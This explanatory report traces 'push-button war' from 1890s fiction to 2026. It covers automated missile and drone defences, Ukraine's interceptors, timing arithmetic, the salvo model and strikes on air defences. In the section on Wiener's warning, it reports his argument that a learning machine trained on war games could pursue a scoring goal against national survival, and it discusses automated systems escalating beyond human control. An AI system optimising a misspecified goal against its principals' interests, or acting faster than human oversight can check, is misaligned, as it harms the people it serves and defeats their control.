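# Push-button war: fast robotic attack, robotic defence and automated escalation

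## What is push-button war?

Push-button war is war in which a single order, or a programmed trigger, sets off robotic attacks faster than people can respond to them. Journalists, soldiers and scientists have used the phrase since the 1940s for almost any fighting that a person could start by touching a control. It can mean killing from a distance with little effort, or attack and response that run with little or no human decision once triggered.

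"Push-button war" can mean fighting at a great distance, with little effort, or with little human decision, and these don't always occur together. A drone pilot who watches a house for hours and then fires a missile from another continent is fighting at a great distance and with little effort, but a person has made every decision and had time to make it. When a warship's gun shoots down a missile close to the hull before any sailor has noticed it, there is almost no distance and almost no human decision. Distance raises its own moral questions, but this report is about the lack of human decision, and the worry that fast attacks will push states to automate their defences until machines can escalate a war without anyone choosing to.

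### The history of the phrase

The image of the fatal button is older than nuclear weapons. In J. F. Sullivan's 1892 story "The End of War", weapons grow steadily more terrible until one person can destroy a nation by pressing a small button. A bumbling gentleman finds the button and presses it without knowing what it does. Rachel Plotnick, a media scholar who retells the story in The MIT Press Reader's *Of War and Electric Death*, found similar fantasies from the same period. In one, a fictional Thomas Edison obliterates England by having his assistant touch button number four, and boasts that he could destroy every country in the world in ten minutes. Fraser, in an essay for the British Academy, connects the superweapon fiction of the time with a hope that such weapons would end war, which may explain Sullivan's title.

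These stories already contain both meanings. The button makes killing remote and effortless, and nobody can call the attack back once someone has pressed it.

The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the phrase is the caption of a 1942 Los Angeles Times cartoon, "Our push button war". The atomic bomb made the phrase common. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein traces talk of "push-button" battles to late August 1945. By November, when the physicist Edward Condon told Congress that the next war would deserve the name "War of the Pushbuttons", the phrase was already something of a cliché. That year, General George C. Marshall described to the New York Times an imaginary war between two scientists, one in Germany and one in Washington. Each pressed buttons that caused enormous explosions in the other's country, until a lucky hit destroyed one of them and his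 buttons. Marshall meant to show how irrational the idea was and how much armies would still need soldiers.

Plotnick also found about 480 stories in the American press that used the phrase between 1945 and 2010. They cluster around a few years, and reporters' concerns were different each time. In 1947, when 66 stories appeared, reporters asked when such a war would become possible, while experts such as the engineer Vannevar Bush complained of exaggeration. In 1957, the year of Sputnik, they asked whose finger would be on the button. During the Kosovo conflict of 1999, they objected that Americans could now bomb people without risking anything themselves, and within a decade writers were making similar objections to drones. By then the phrase mostly referred to fighting from a distance and had largely stopped expressing the fear of a process that nobody can halt.

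Wellerstein points out that there has never been a single nuclear button. The American president is not at the missile silo, so launch authority has to pass through other people, and two of them must turn keys at the same time on different sides of a room to launch a land-based missile. A government could in theory replace the whole chain with one automatic control, but this would be technically difficult and would introduce new kinds of error. It would also remove people who can doubt what their screens show them, as officers have done during nuclear false alarms. In the modern sense, push-button war means war fought with systems designed to work without those people.

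### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shifted the worry from the person pressing the button to the program that would control when it was pressed. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, and had developed it during the Second World War through work on a device for predicting where anti-aircraft guns should aim. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal Science, Wiener (1960) thought it quite likely that learning machines would come to "program the pushing of the button in a new push-button war".

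Wiener's model was a machine that played checkers. It scored each possible move by factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, then adjusted the weight of each factor by studying the record of past games, and it could beat the man who had programmed it. A machine that learned war this way would need a record of real push-button wars, but humanity would probably be extinct before there had been enough of them. Weapons would also have changed so much in the meantime that the early lessons no longer applied. The programmers would therefore have to train the machine on war games, much as staff officers train. But if the game's rules for winning differ from what the country wants, Wiener argued, the machine may well produce a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

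Wiener's other argument is about time and does not depend on learning. Human control works by feedback: a person sees what the machine is doing, judges it and acts. When the machine runs much faster than the person, the information arrives late, and even a working off switch is useless if he does not know in time that he should press it. By the time a driver reacts to what he sees, he may already have hit the wall. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he does not sense where his limbs are.

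Wiener argued from general principles and a board game, and gave no evidence about actual weapons. He guessed that armed forces were probably already using learning automata of some kind. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) treats the article as a symbol of a new way of thinking about people and machines, which took hold as computers spread through industry. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Of Wiener's two points, the one about time applies more widely, because it also covers defences that follow fixed rules. Such a defence has no learned policy to go wrong, but it can still act faster than its crew.

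### A ship's gun and the basic terms

Fast machines of this sort have been at sea for decades. The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre Gatling gun that the US Navy mounts on its ships to stop missiles that have got past every other defence. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the Navy, says the gun is built to meet threats seconds from impact with automated responses "that exceed human reaction times". According to the US Navy, the gun can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage threats by itself, then check whether it has destroyed the target. The Phalanx is an automated defence, meaning that it detects an attack and responds to it without a separate human order for each shot.

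A gun of this type might have several settings. On one, it tracks an incoming missile, then waits for an officer to approve the shot. This wait is a *human decision point*, a step at which the machine cannot continue until a person approves. On another setting, the gun fires on its own unless the officer uses a switch to stop it. This is *human supervision*, in which the machine acts unless a person stops it.

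The two arrangements differ in what happens if the officer does nothing, perhaps because he is confused or looking at another screen. With a decision point, the gun does not fire and the missile may hit the ship. Under supervision, the gun fires, even if the object on the radar is really a friendly aircraft. Supervision also depends on the officer having time to intervene, and if the whole engagement lasts a few seconds, he has no real chance to use the switch.

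Setting the gun to automatic is an act of *delegation*, which gives a machine authority in advance to act within stated limits of target, place, time and force. A captain might allow the gun to fire only at fast objects heading for the ship, only in one sector of the sky, and only until the ship has cleared a narrow strait. The captain still exercises judgment, but does so beforehand, without knowing what will approach the ship.

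*Escalation* is an increase in the force used, the targets attacked or the area of a conflict. A ship's gun that destroys a missile over open water does not escalate the conflict. If the ship's computer also launched missiles at the aircraft that had fired and the airfield it came from, the fighting would have new targets and a wider area, and nobody aboard might have chosen either.

Official categories are slightly different. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This definition includes weapons under human supervision. A weapon with a human decision point is roughly what the Pentagon calls "semi-autonomous" and academics call "human in the loop", according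 to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, while human supervision is closest to "human on the loop". US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), although American officials often talk as though it did.

### The argument in five steps

Paul Scharre set out most of the modern argument about push-button war in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons. The point about late human control is Wiener's.

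1. Attacks become faster than human response. Missiles, and perhaps one day swarms of cooperating drones, leave the defender too little time to notice, judge and give an order.
2. Defenders automate. They hand detection and firing to machines, as navies have done with close-in guns.
3. The automated defences become targets. An attacker who wants to get through has to blind, exhaust or destroy the machines in the way.
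4. Each side gains by acting early. If a first blow can cripple the other side's machines, waiting is expensive, and each government knows that the other can work this out too.
5. Programmed responses feed one another. One side's automatic reply registers on the other side's sensors as a fresh attack, and the exchange grows without a new order from anyone.

Several newer terms overlap with push-button war. A *flash war* is the outcome in the last step, escalation by automated systems that react to one another faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crashes" that high-speed trading programs have caused in financial markets. A *battlefield singularity*, a phrase that Scharre credits to Chinese scholars, is the point at which the overall pace of combat becomes too fast for humans to control. *Hyperwar* is fighting at that pace, although Scharre's interviewer used the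 word as another name for the singularity. Push-button war can be more limited, since a single robotic salvo that draws no reply would qualify if the people under attack had no time to respond.

The five steps include different kinds of claims. The claim that attacks can outrun people is about technology, and comparing the time a weapon takes to arrive with the time a crew takes to act could in principle settle it. The claim that programmed responses feed one another is also mostly about technology, because it concerns what happens when each system senses the other's output, but it is much harder to test. Scharre notes that a military can test its own systems and still not know how they will interact with the enemy's. An enemy will not provide its software for such tests.

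Militaries can choose whether to automate their defences, though Scharre thinks the competitive pressure to do so is strong. He quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Still, militaries often own machines that can do more than they are allowed to do. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission alone, yet Just Security reports, from a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, that an operator must make the final decision on each attack. Russia seems to have chosen differently. In February 2025 it deployed a drone called the V2U, which can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

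Whether defences become targets depends partly on engineering and partly on choice. Air defences rely on radars, which have to transmit, and from the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy transmitting radars. But the attacker chooses whether to strike the radars first. The gain from acting early depends on how many weapons would survive a first strike, which designers can influence. It also depends on what each government believes about the other, which is outside the designers' control. Even if the gain is large, an attack happens only if someone decides to launch it or has already written that decision into a program.

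The argument depends on every one of its steps, so it matters which of them people can choose to change. If a force can absorb a first strike, its enemy gains much less by acting early, however fast the missiles are. If a human had to approve any retaliation, the exchange would not escalate by itself, even if the guns on both sides fired automatically at whatever came near them.

American officials have lately leaned towards automation, though no physical constraint required them to. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". (A saturation attack sends more attackers at once than the defence can engage in the time available.) The permission covered bases and vehicles with people in them, and it excluded human targets. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* replaced that directive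 in January 2023. Under the new text, Breaking Defense reported, supervised weapons that protect *unmanned* vehicles also need no review by senior officials, provided that they fire at equipment and not at people.

Those rules are being revised. On 5 June 2026 President Trump, in a memorandum, told the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days according to Just Security. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says the update could radically change the American approach. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic forces across the services. He said it was needed because "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand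 AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a concept, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and Hegseth has given his officials until 1 October 2027 to prepare for it.

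## Why would a very fast attack push the defence towards automation?

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a warship's radar until the missile is fairly close, so even an excellent radar gives the crew limited time to respond. Simple arithmetic shows how much of that time is left for a human decision. It also shows that the speed of an attack pushes defenders to automate some parts of their work long before others.

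### How long does the defender have?

A radar can first detect a low-flying object at a distance of about

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the object in metres. The number 4.12 comes from the size of the Earth, with an allowance for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly downwards so that they reach a little beyond the visible horizon.

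Suppose a ship carries its radar 25 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 4 metres. The radar can first detect the missile about 29 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 96 seconds later. At 900 metres per second, it arrives in 32 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding. The radar has to follow the object for long enough to confirm that it is real and establish its course, and an interceptor needs time to fly out and meet it. If tracking takes 10 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 12, the budget looks like this:

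| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 96 s | 32 s |
| Tracking | 10 s | 10 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 12 s | 12 s |
| Time left for deciding | 74 s | 10 s |

In this illustrative example, the second missile is three times as fast as the first but leaves only about a seventh of the time for deciding, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take as long as before. The same effect would hold for real ships, though the figures would differ. With the figures used here, a missile travelling at about 1,300 metres per second, nearly four times the speed of sound, would leave no time for deciding.

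The table's figures also favour the defender, because they assume the interceptor meets the missile right at the hull. A captain who wants to destroy the missile 2 kilometres away loses another 7 seconds in the slow case and 2 in the fast one. The captain might also want time for a second shot in case the first one misses. If checking the result takes 5 seconds and another interceptor takes 12 seconds to fly, the slow missile still leaves 57 seconds for the original decision. There is no time for a second shot at the fast missile, even if a computer makes the first decision instantly.

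An alert officer who is expecting an attack can probably approve a shot at one missile in ten seconds, if the computer has already marked the target. He would not have time to telephone anyone or check whether the radar was faulty.

A ship can also gain time without automation if its radar is placed higher. With a radar 50 metres above the water instead of 25, the officer facing the fast missile would have almost 20 seconds instead of 10. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres would have a horizon about 400 kilometres away. If it could distinguish the missile from the waves at that distance, the ship would have more than seven minutes of warning. When a navy says it has no time for human decisions, part of the reason may be that it has not bought enough radar aircraft.

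### What changes when there are many attackers?

Saturation is harder to deal with. If 60 drones are 90 seconds away and one operator needs 8 seconds to examine each drone and approve a shot at it, he can handle 11 and the other 49 get through. Six operators could deal with all 60 if no two picked the same drone. But if the attacker sends 120, the defender needs 11 operators, and it is usually easier to build 60 more drones than to train 5 more people.

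Ukraine already has this problem. *Дрони почнуть боротися з дронами*, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's account of New York Times reporting, describes SkyFall, a company that says it can make 50,000 interceptor drones a month. The main problem is a shortage of trained operators.

But the calculation assumes that a person must give a separate order for each drone. An officer could instead spend 20 seconds looking at the whole raid and then authorise all 60 engagements with a single order. That would leave 70 seconds for the machines to assign interceptors, aim and fire.

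Speed therefore forces defenders to automate the *execution* of a defence before its *authorisation*. In the example, no human team of a reasonable size could aim and time 60 shots in 90 seconds, but one person could still decide whether to start shooting. The machine has to take over that decision only when there is too little time for even one order, as there would be with a missile at 1,300 metres per second or a raid that appeared a few seconds away. A person would then have to delegate the decision before the attack.

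An officer who approves 60 engagements with a single order has little chance of noticing that one of the targets is a friendly aircraft. This is a reason to worry about how much he can check, but it does not show that the speed of the attack has made it impossible for him to decide.

### How do existing defences divide the work?

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, but that crews have not used the automated modes widely in combat. The best-known systems divide the work between people and machines differently, depending mostly on how much time there is to respond.

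Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, connects the ship's radar, computers and missiles. Officers can write rules in advance that describe a threat by features such as speed, height and course. On some settings, when a tracked object fits the rules, the computer recommends a response and waits for approval. On the most automatic setting, it can launch missiles at any tracked object that fits the rules, unless someone stops it.

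The Phalanx gun, as the last line of defence, has much less time. If it opens fire at about one and a half kilometres, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second is 5 seconds away, and one at 900 metres per second is less than 2 seconds away. The gun's radar tracks both the target and the gun's own bullets, and the computer corrects the aim during firing, which no gunner could do by hand. The crew choose the mode and can hold fire.

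Patriot, an American system that defends places on land, gives its crew more choice. The computer classifies the objects on the radar, ranks them by the danger they pose and matches them to launchers. One mode has a human decision point for each engagement. The automatic mode has only human supervision, and the operator may have very little time to intervene against a ballistic missile. (Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, in the Iraq war.)

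Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets, uses a computer to predict where each rocket will land. It reduces saturation by ignoring those heading for open ground. Soldiers in a control cabin watch the process and can intervene. Public descriptions differ on how much separate approval each launch needs.

Tanks have the least time. A rocket fired from 200 metres away at 250 metres per second hits in eight tenths of a second. A person needs about a quarter of that time just to react to a light coming on, without judging anything. Vehicle protection systems such as the Israeli Trophy therefore work automatically. A radar detects the rocket, a computer works out whether it will hit the vehicle, and if so the system fires a burst of metal at it. The crew decide only when to switch the system on, and they must consider whether their own infantry are walking beside the tank.

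Computer networks can be under attack for some time before anyone has read the first alert. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, at first doubled the number of infected computers about every eight and a half seconds. Within ten minutes it had infected most of the vulnerable machines. Companies and armed forces let security software respond to such attacks without waiting for human approval, for example by blocking suspicious traffic or disconnecting a computer that starts to behave strangely. Administrators write the rules beforehand and review the results afterwards, much as officers do with Aegis. A mistake usually does less harm than it would with a missile, because someone can reconnect the computer, although cutting off a radar station at the wrong moment could be disastrous. Software that broke into the attacker's computers in reply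 would, by contrast, act outside the defender's own network, and the machine it damaged might belong to a third party whose computer the attacker had taken over.

### What has happened in Ukraine?

The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how defenders respond to speed, because Russia has recently made its attack drones much faster. The older Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds as the Geran-2, flew at up to 200 kilometres per hour. The newer models have jet engines. In NDTV's *600 Km Per Hour Drones Launched In Waves*, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, says the Geran-4 cruises at 300 to 400 kilometres per hour and can reach 500 for short periods, while the Geran-5 reaches roughly 600. *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* (Moskalenko, 2026) puts the top speed of the newer drones at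 more than 800.

Russia's use of jet-powered drones has also grown quickly. It used about 180 in the whole of 2025, according to *Nie jesteśmy w stanie ich dogonić*, an article on the Polish news site Interia. RBC-Ukraine's *Повітряний терор* gives about 1,500 for July 2026 and more than 2,700 for September.

Ukraine's mobile fire groups, small teams that shoot at drones from trucks, are affected by this most directly. Faster drones can cut their reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). A drone flying at 600 kilometres per hour travels one kilometre in six seconds.

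The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026) describes one such group, three men with a heavy machine gun. A command post sends them a drone's direction, height and distance, but the reported position is often slightly wrong, so they must then find the drone themselves. They may fire only within a set sector, to avoid endangering civilians or friendly aircraft. The gunner has to work out how far ahead of the drone to aim. "Firing isn't difficult. Making the calculations is," one of the men told the newspaper. The gunner has about five seconds to engage the drone.

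Low flight, like jet engines, can leave a crew only seconds to respond. In spring 2025 the commander of another fire group already said his crew had "five or six seconds" to find, target and destroy low-flying drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's Shahed drones are getting more dangerous*. Ground radars have trouble detecting low drones for the same reason that a ship's radar detects a low missile late.

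Ukraine has responded by automating the calculation. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced on 4 October 2026 that at least 12 robotic gun turrets were in place in Kyiv, with another 8 planned for the surrounding region. According to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), a radar tracks the drone while a camera and software compute where it is going, and the gun fires a burst timed so that the drone flies into it. Ukraine's air force says the turrets have already shot down jet-powered drones. NV does not report whether a person has to approve each burst.

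Interceptor drones have changed in a similar way. In the older method, which Moskalenko describes, a radar team spots a Shahed and a crew launches a small drone towards it. The radar can guide the pilot only to the right area, so he must find the Shahed through the drone's camera, which cloud or fog can prevent. He then approaches from behind and rams it with the drone or detonates the drone nearby. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, says that a new system automates 95% of the process. According to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, an operator still selects the target and orders the strike. The drone then flies to the target, recognises it and locks on without further help.

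SkyFall's interceptor works in much the same way. UNIAN reports that the company trained the interceptor's software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions, and that in a demonstration the software spotted a decoy long before the pilot did. A person still had to make the final decision to attack.

The 95% figure comes from a minister promoting the technology, and it is unclear what it is a percentage of. Even so, Ukraine has divided the work as the arithmetic would lead one to expect. It has automated the flying and aiming, where seconds matter, while a human still decides which target these interceptors attack.

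Faster decisions would also solve only part of the problem. An anti-drone commander known as "Ramzes" described to Interia an interceptor flying at 310 kilometres per hour in pursuit of a Shahed flying at 300. The interceptor would need half an hour to close a five-kilometre gap, and its battery would run out long before that. His rule of thumb is that an interceptor should be at least 25% faster than its target. Software cannot make the interceptor fly faster, though it can launch it earlier or place it in the drone's path.

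Ukrainians disagree about how much automation would help. Kyrylo Lyukov, head of unmanned technology work at a Ukrainian charity, argued in RBC-Ukraine's article that automation and better detection were the only way forward, because small interceptors that fly fast enough can stay in the air only briefly. But the makers of the Sting S, a new high-speed interceptor, said in the same article that pilots using remote control had destroyed most of the jet-powered targets in its trials. Crewed aircraft also matter. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* reports the General Staff's claim that Ukrainian forces shot down nearly 60% of Geran-4s over three months, with F-16s and other fighter jets playing a significant part.

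Ukraine used to shoot down around 95% of the older drones. The fall to 60% is good evidence that speed weakens a defence, but much weaker evidence that human decisions caused it, because the new drones also fly higher and outrun most interceptors, and Ukraine is short of the missiles that could catch them.

#### Jamming

Jamming gives armies another reason to automate, whatever the speed of the attack. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio signal, which an enemy can drown out. According to Bondar, newer Gerans carry equipment that disrupts an interceptor's video link in the last part of the chase. The pilot then has no picture to steer by, but software on board the interceptor can keep following the target.

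Automation of this kind can be quite limited. If the pilot chose the target before the link failed, the software only finishes the flight. Both armies also avoid radio jamming by flying drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which carries the video. Russia's V2U can reportedly choose its own targets, which is much more automation than jamming alone would require. When Scharre spoke to 80,000 Hours, most of the drones at the front were still under remote control, and they were not yet cooperating as swarms.

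#### Interceptors outside Ukraine

Ukraine's methods have begun to spread. British factories are producing the Octopus, an interceptor that Ukraine licensed in January 2026, according to Gândul's *Ucraina pregătește introducerea dronelor interceptoare autonome împotriva Shahed-urilor rusești*. In March, Ukrainian crews shot down Shaheds over the United Arab Emirates, their first such operation abroad according to Intelligence Online's *Ukraine air defences struggle against Russia's jet-powered drones* (2026). The Emirates have had difficulty using the interceptors themselves. Their sky is full of civil and military aircraft, so Shaheds are hard to pick out. Operators who lack good detection equipment sometimes launch as soon as they see something and use up too many interceptors. They need a better picture of the sky, and a system that fired faster on the same poor information would probably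 make things worse.

### When does speed not require automation?

A weapon's speed and starting distance determine how long the defender has to respond. Deciding faster helps only if the decision takes too long. A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. If a president takes ten minutes to choose a response, a computer that chose in a thousandth of a second would save ten minutes, but the defender might have no use for them. In some cases the extra time would help, for example by letting bombers take off or leaving time for a second shot at the missile.

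At short range, however, speed really could force a military to automate authorisation. ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gives the example of two hostile swarms of autonomous weapons close together during a crisis. Either swarm could destroy the other within seconds, so the control software would have to react very fast to use its weapons before losing them. But this depends on the swarms being so close. At 900 metres per second, a missile crosses 3 kilometres in about 3 seconds and 100 kilometres in almost 2 minutes. Commanders could choose to keep the swarms further apart.

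States also hope to deter some attacks that they do not expect to stop. No country can reliably intercept a large nuclear attack, so governments rely on the threat of retaliation. A country with a secure second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive an attack, can retaliate hours or days later and does not have to decide before the enemy's missiles arrive. A government that fears losing its missiles in their silos has less time and, as Scharre points out, a reason to launch them on warning of an attack. Moving the weapons to submarines would relieve that pressure without giving any decision to a computer.

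In "When Speed Kills", a 2019 article about autonomous weapons, the political scientist Michael Horowitz examined how speed affects deterrence. His talk on the same subject, GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, concentrates on the weapons' greater speed and the reduced human control over them. According to Grauer's (2020) summary in *Article Review 137*, the article's conclusions are cautious. Fast weapons could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis, but it might hold back because it would not know how reliable its own weapons were or what rules the enemy had programmed into the weapons that would respond. Horowitz did not expect autonomous weapons to upset peacetime stability in the short term, though he was less sure about the long term. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, had been more pessimistic and argued that these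 weapons would make crises less stable.

Uncertainty can make leaders hesitate only if they feel it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes an early period in the life of many technologies when people trust them more than they deserve. A government with that much trust in its weapons would be the least likely to hesitate, even though the weapons would be at their least reliable.

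In the same article, Horowitz describes how the speed of conventional war could put pressure on nuclear decisions. Leaders who feared losing a conventional war before they had time to consider nuclear weapons properly might prepare to launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to fire. Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that this would happen. Countries already plan for sudden conventional defeat, and leaders generally dislike giving up control over escalation.

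He adds that automation can also give people more time to decide. An algorithm that recognised a missile launch sooner would leave a leader longer to consider it. Likewise, on the warship, if better software cut the tracking time from 10 seconds to 4, the officer facing the fast missile would have 16 seconds to decide instead of 10.

Horowitz expects the choice between these uses of automation to depend largely on how secure a country feels. A government that is confident in its second-strike force has less reason to accept the risks of handing nuclear functions to AI. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted because they feel more vulnerable. He acknowledges that this prediction is theoretical, because armed forces have barely begun to put modern AI into their nuclear systems and there is little evidence to test it.

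## Why do defensive robots become targets?

An air-defence battery beside an airfield becomes a target because it can shoot down the missiles an enemy fires at the airfield. The enemy could saturate the battery, blind its radar, jam its communications, trick its crew into using up their interceptors, or destroy it before the main attack. The target loop begins if the defender then buys another battery to guard the first, because the enemy now has a reason to attack the new battery as well.

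The loop can end, because at some point attackers lose more than they gain by attacking the defence. A simple model of missile combat roughly estimates that point.

### The salvo model

Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, described a missile battle between warships with one short equation for each side. Wayne Hughes worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School and wanted to know what makes a warship worth its cost: more missiles, better defences, or a tougher hull. In slightly different letters from his, the equation is

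units lost = (A × s − D × i) ÷ h

where A is the number of attackers, s is the number of accurate shots each attacker fires, D is the number of defenders, i is the number of shots each defender can intercept, and h is the number of hits that put one defender out of action. The result cannot be less than zero or more than D. Hughes counted ships out of action, because a ship that cannot fight is no longer a threat, and sinking it takes two to four times as much ordnance.

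Suppose 10 attackers fire 3 shots each at 10 defenders. Each defender can intercept 2 shots, and 2 hits disable a defender. The defenders intercept 20 of the 30 shots, and the other 10 disable 5 defenders. If the attackers had first disabled the interceptors of 5 defenders, the other 5 defenders could intercept only 10 shots, and the remaining 20 would disable all 10 defenders.

The attacker needs 20 hits to put all 10 defending ships out of action. That takes 40 missiles if every ship's interceptors work, but only 30 if the interceptors on 5 ships are disabled, because each ship's interceptors would have stopped 2 missiles. Disabling interceptors first is therefore worthwhile when it takes fewer missiles than they would have stopped. If one missile per ship is enough to disable the interceptors on those 5 ships, the whole attack takes 35 missiles instead of 40. If it takes three per ship,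 the attack needs 45, and the attacker would do better to fire everything at the ships in one salvo.

A defence that can protect itself often isn't worth attacking first. If a ship can intercept 2 missiles, an enemy must fire 3 at its radar to disable it, which saves only the 2 that the ship would have stopped. Attacking the ship first makes more sense if the enemy plans several raids. If the ship would reload and stop 2 missiles in each of five raids, firing 3 to disable it before the first raid saves 10. A shared radar is a more attractive target because more interceptions depend on it. If 20 interceptions depended on one radar, disabling it could save the enemy up to 20 missiles.

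The attacker may not need to destroy anything to weaken the defence. In a longer version of the model, Hughes multiplied each side's interceptions by a number between 0 and 1 to represent its readiness. If jamming or surprise cuts that number to one half, the 10 defenders intercept 10 shots instead of 20 and all 10 defenders are lost, just as if the attacker had disabled 5 sets of interceptors. Decoys work similarly. Each one that draws an interceptor saves the attacker a real missile, so decoys are worth sending if they are cheaper than missiles. Russia sends cheap decoy drones among its armed ones for this reason.

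A defence that is only just strong enough can fail after losing a few machines. In the example, 15 defenders would stop all 30 shots, but with 14 defenders some would get through. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) reports a sharper effect in simulated attacks on one valuable unit, where the defence went abruptly from failing to succeeding as the number of defenders rose past a critical point. That number varied with the model and the quality of the weapons, so a real commander could not know exactly how many machines they could lose before the defence failed.

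Hughes's equation is better for explaining why an attacker would target the defences than for predicting what would happen. He assumed that the attacker spreads its shots evenly and that the defence stops every accurate shot until it runs out of capacity, whereas real defences miss some shots long before then. He also described a thesis in which T. R. Beall found that simple equations could reproduce historical sea battles only when he used numbers observed in those battles. Hughes thought that even a very detailed model would predict nothing without those numbers.

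### Attacks on air defences, from 1982 to 2026

Israel's attack on Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in June 1982 is the classic case of an air force attacking the defences first. Israel already knew the danger of leaving such batteries in place. In the war of October 1973 it lost 108 aircraft, nearly three quarters of them to ground-based missiles and guns, according to the CIA's *Israel-Lebanon* (1983).

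Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) describes the 1982 attack, largely from the recollections of David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force. Israeli drones had tested the frequencies of the Syrian radars before the war, and aircrews had practised for months against dummy batteries in the Negev desert. On 9 June, drones flew in first to get the Syrians to turn on their radars. F-4 Phantoms then fired missiles that home in on radar signals. Once a battery was blind, aircraft could come back and bomb the rest of it. The Israelis destroyed all 19 batteries within two hours and lost no aircraft in doing so. (The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* says that they destroyed 15 of the 19.)

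Israel had good reason to make this effort because its ground forces in Lebanon needed air support throughout the campaign, and each battery it removed made every later flight safer.

The Soviet Union soon gave Syria more defences, including new radars, SA-5 missiles with Soviet crews, and an automated air-defence command system, according to the CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984). The memorandum gives a mainly political explanation for this apparent next turn of the loop. Moscow needed to repair its relations with Syria, and the SA-5s had marginal military value. Ivry recalled that Syria's defence minister expected the next war to be fought with surface-to-surface missiles, and that Syria began buying Scuds. A state whose defences have failed may decide to spend its money on offensive weapons.

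Iran attacked American radars in the first days of the US and Israeli strikes on it in 2026. For the CNN report *Radar bases housing key US missile interceptor hit in Jordan and UAE*, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore (2026) examined satellite images of an air base in Jordan more than 500 miles from Iran. The images suggested that Iran had destroyed the radar of a THAAD battery, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles. Two craters nearby suggested that this took several attempts. The radar cost almost half a billion dollars, and the United States has only eight THAAD batteries. Iran also hit sheds used for THAAD radars at two sites in the United Arab Emirates, though the journalists could not tell whether any radars were inside.

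By the end of October, the Associated Press had used satellite images to document more than 115 missile and drone strikes on 26 sites. *First the radars, then the rest* (Ynetnews, 2026), which presents the AP investigation, describes a methodical assault on American bases and puts the losses in the billions of dollars. The United States has since moved aircraft and other equipment out of the Persian Gulf.

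Satellite images show what Iran hit, but not how many missiles it fired or what else it was aiming at. Losing the radar also did not make the THAAD battery useless, because other sensors can do part of the radar's work. Still, Iran hit radars in several places within days, as one would expect from an attacker that planned many more raids. THAAD should be combined with systems such as Patriot that can protect the battery, according to Avaz's *Uništeni THAAD radari*, a Bosnian account of the CNN findings. But Patriot has its own radar, which an enemy could attack in turn.

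Russia began its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 with missile strikes on radars and air-defence batteries. It hit many fixed sites, but most of the mobile batteries survived because their crews had moved them shortly before.

#### What difference does automation make?

Armies attack defences because the defences work, whether or not those defences are robotic. The Syrian batteries that Israel attacked in 1982 had human crews, and Israel's Cabinet debated the attack that morning before approving it. But automation may make some attacks easier. A battery programmed to turn on its radar whenever a certain kind of aircraft approaches will do so every time, so an enemy who has learned the rule can trigger the radar with a cheap drone.

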